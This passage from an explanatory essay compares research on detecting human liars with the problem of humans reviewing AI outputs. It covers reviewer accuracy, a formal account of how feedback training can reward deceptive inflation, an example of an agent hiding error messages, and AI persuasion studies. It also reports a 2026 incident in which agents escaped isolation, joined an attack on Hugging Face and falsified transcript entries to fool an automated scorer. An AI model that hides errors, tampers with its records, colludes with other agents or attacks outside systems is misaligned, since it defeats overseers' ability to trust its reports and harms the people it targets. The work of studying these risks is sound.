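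Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who directly accused a chatbot were right less often than those who did not (50.6% against 60.2%), although this difference could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that accusing the chatbot let it give a convincing denial.

### Borderline cases: plausible

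Observers recognise very drunk people much more easily than moderately drunk ones. If reviewers of AI outputs followed a similar pattern, they would catch gross errors and miss slight ones. The closest evidence is that Park's participants overlooked missing steps about twice as often as contradictions. However, these are different kinds of error rather than milder and more severe forms of the same one.

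The Anthropic experiment also shows a limit to the comparison. Nearly everyone notices extreme drunkenness, but 86% of the testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, presumably because many of them did not read it properly.

### Little gain from experience: unsupported

Experience does little to improve people's accuracy at judging lies or drunkenness, perhaps because they rarely learn whether they were right. Reviewers of AI outputs can often find out, since a programmer can run the code and a fact-checker can look for a better source. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people became better at checking facts with practice.

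Subject knowledge should also help people review AI outputs more than it helps them detect lies. A chemist may know that an AI model's answer is wrong, but a police officer can't tell from years of experience where a suspect was last night. The reviewers in the study by Xu and colleagues were lay people, and individuals answered only 38% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly. The researchers warn that experts' results could be very different, particularly on tasks of that kind.

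With experience, reviewers of deceptive transcripts might learn where agents tend to cut corners, or they might just become quicker to approve. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

### Appearance and style: measured for wording

A model's tone can mislead a reviewer, even though the model has no clothes or age to judge it by. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a few confident words made people less likely to report an error, although the tone gave no information about whether the explanation was sound.

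Reviewers would still be wrong to ignore style altogether. In the festival game, hedging was one of the better signs of the deceptive chatbot. Confident wording can therefore be useful evidence in some sets of outputs but not in others, and a reviewer can't tell which without a sample of outputs already known to be true or false.

### What a reviewer can check

A model has no face, voice or body for a reviewer to observe. This makes the reviewer's job only slightly harder, because most of what helps people detect lies seems to be in the words.

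Reviewers also have an advantage over most observers because they can reread a passage, run a program and compare an agent's account of its work with a log. They did fairly well on the Web of Lies conversations, where they could look up the disputed fact. The festival players had only the chatbots' own accounts of an invented crime, and they distinguished lies from truth about as poorly as people judging human liars.

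The two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the evidence from studies of people, in which interviewers did better when they could compare a suspect's story with fingerprints. The lie-detection figures are probably a better guide to reviewers who have no evidence to check an output against than to those who do.

### When training rewards what looks good

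Human liars adapt to the people they are trying to fool, but nobody trains them on millions of recorded judgements, which is close to what RLHF does with a model. The experiment by Wen and colleagues raised the possibility that such training makes errors harder to notice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how this could happen when reviewers see only part of what a model did.

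In their account, everything a model does has a true value, G, which is how good the reviewer would consider it with full information. The reviewer sees only part of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The expected value under that belief is the apparent value, G_obs. If developers treat the reviewer's ratings as though they were based on everything, training will favour a high G_obs instead of a high G. A reviewer can go wrong in two directions:

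overestimation error = G_obs − G when this is positive, otherwise zero

underestimation error = G − G_obs when this is positive, otherwise zero

When each output is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0) and the reviewer can only approve or reject it, the average overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved.

Lang and colleagues compare a model trained to look as good as possible with an ideal model that is as good as possible. The trained model shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the ideal model and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it is actually worse than the ideal model but has a lower average underestimation error, because it gives up value to make its good work visible.

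They prove that a trained model that falls short of the ideal must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the ideal model does not itself look as good as possible. The reason is simple arithmetic:

average G_obs − average G = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained model looks better than the ideal one but is actually worse, so the left side is larger for the trained model. The right side can be larger only if overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

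#### Trusting and suspicious reviewers

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half of the time and success earns 10 points. A visible failure loses 5 points, and a hidden one loses 8 because the user does not know to fix it. Doing nothing scores zero. When the log shows no error message, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or did nothing.

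| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value to a trusting reviewer | Apparent value to a suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The trusting reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a log showing no errors conceals a failure, and the suspicious one thinks the chance is 90%. An agent trained on the trusting reviewer's ratings would learn to hide its errors. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer improves the agent's ratings once the reviewer puts the chance above 62.5%.

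Changing a reviewer's response bias, for example by making them more suspicious, can replace one fault with the other. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A reviewer who takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing will train it to print a long log that nobody wants to read, a fault called overjustification. Showing the reviewer more of what happened addresses the cause of both faults.

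Lang and colleagues also tried training that takes account of what the reviewer cannot see. In small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four cases in which ordinary RLHF did not. But the reviewer was simulated, and the training procedure was given exactly what that reviewer would believe. A real person's beliefs would have to be estimated, and the paper shows that in some situations even unlimited ratings would not be enough to determine what the person wants.

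The theorem proves that an incentive exists under idealised conditions. It does not measure how strongly commercial training follows that incentive, and the work involved no real reviewers. This evidence makes it plausible that current models engage in deceptive inflation. The disputed Wen experiment remains the closest test with people.

### Persuasion

AI models may also be more persuasive than the people in lie-detection experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or AI model trying to persuade them. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

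In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can produce. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

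Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a model could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were forming opinions or deciding whether to give money, and had no record to check for errors. A reviewer who reads a finished transcript is also less exposed to this influence than one who discusses the model's conduct with it. Models can plausibly talk reviewers out of justified doubts, and the results suggest that long, fact-filled explanations deserve particular care.

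### More records than people can read

An incident in July 2026 shows how volume can change the reviewer's task. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

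According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the records. These included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person who needs 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens would need 50 hours to read a million. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take that person more than 30 years of full-time reading.

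The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and pick out short passages for people to inspect. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view in the transcripts they read. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it gave a harmful code change an innocent description.

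METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was also harder to trust because about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

Reading a random sample is a partial solution. It gives a good estimate of common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. If 1% of transcripts contain serious deception, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them about 74% of the time.

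The incident also weakens one of the reviewer's main advantages over an observer, an exact record. Many agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and some developed ways to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the entries it found were small tests and easy to spot, but its automated search had missed some, and more skilful tampering would be harder to find.

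The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though it revealed what they were doing. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The agents seem to have focused on the part of the record they expected the scorer to check. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive that scorer, not human reviewers, so the incident does not show how they would have behaved had they expected a person to read everything.
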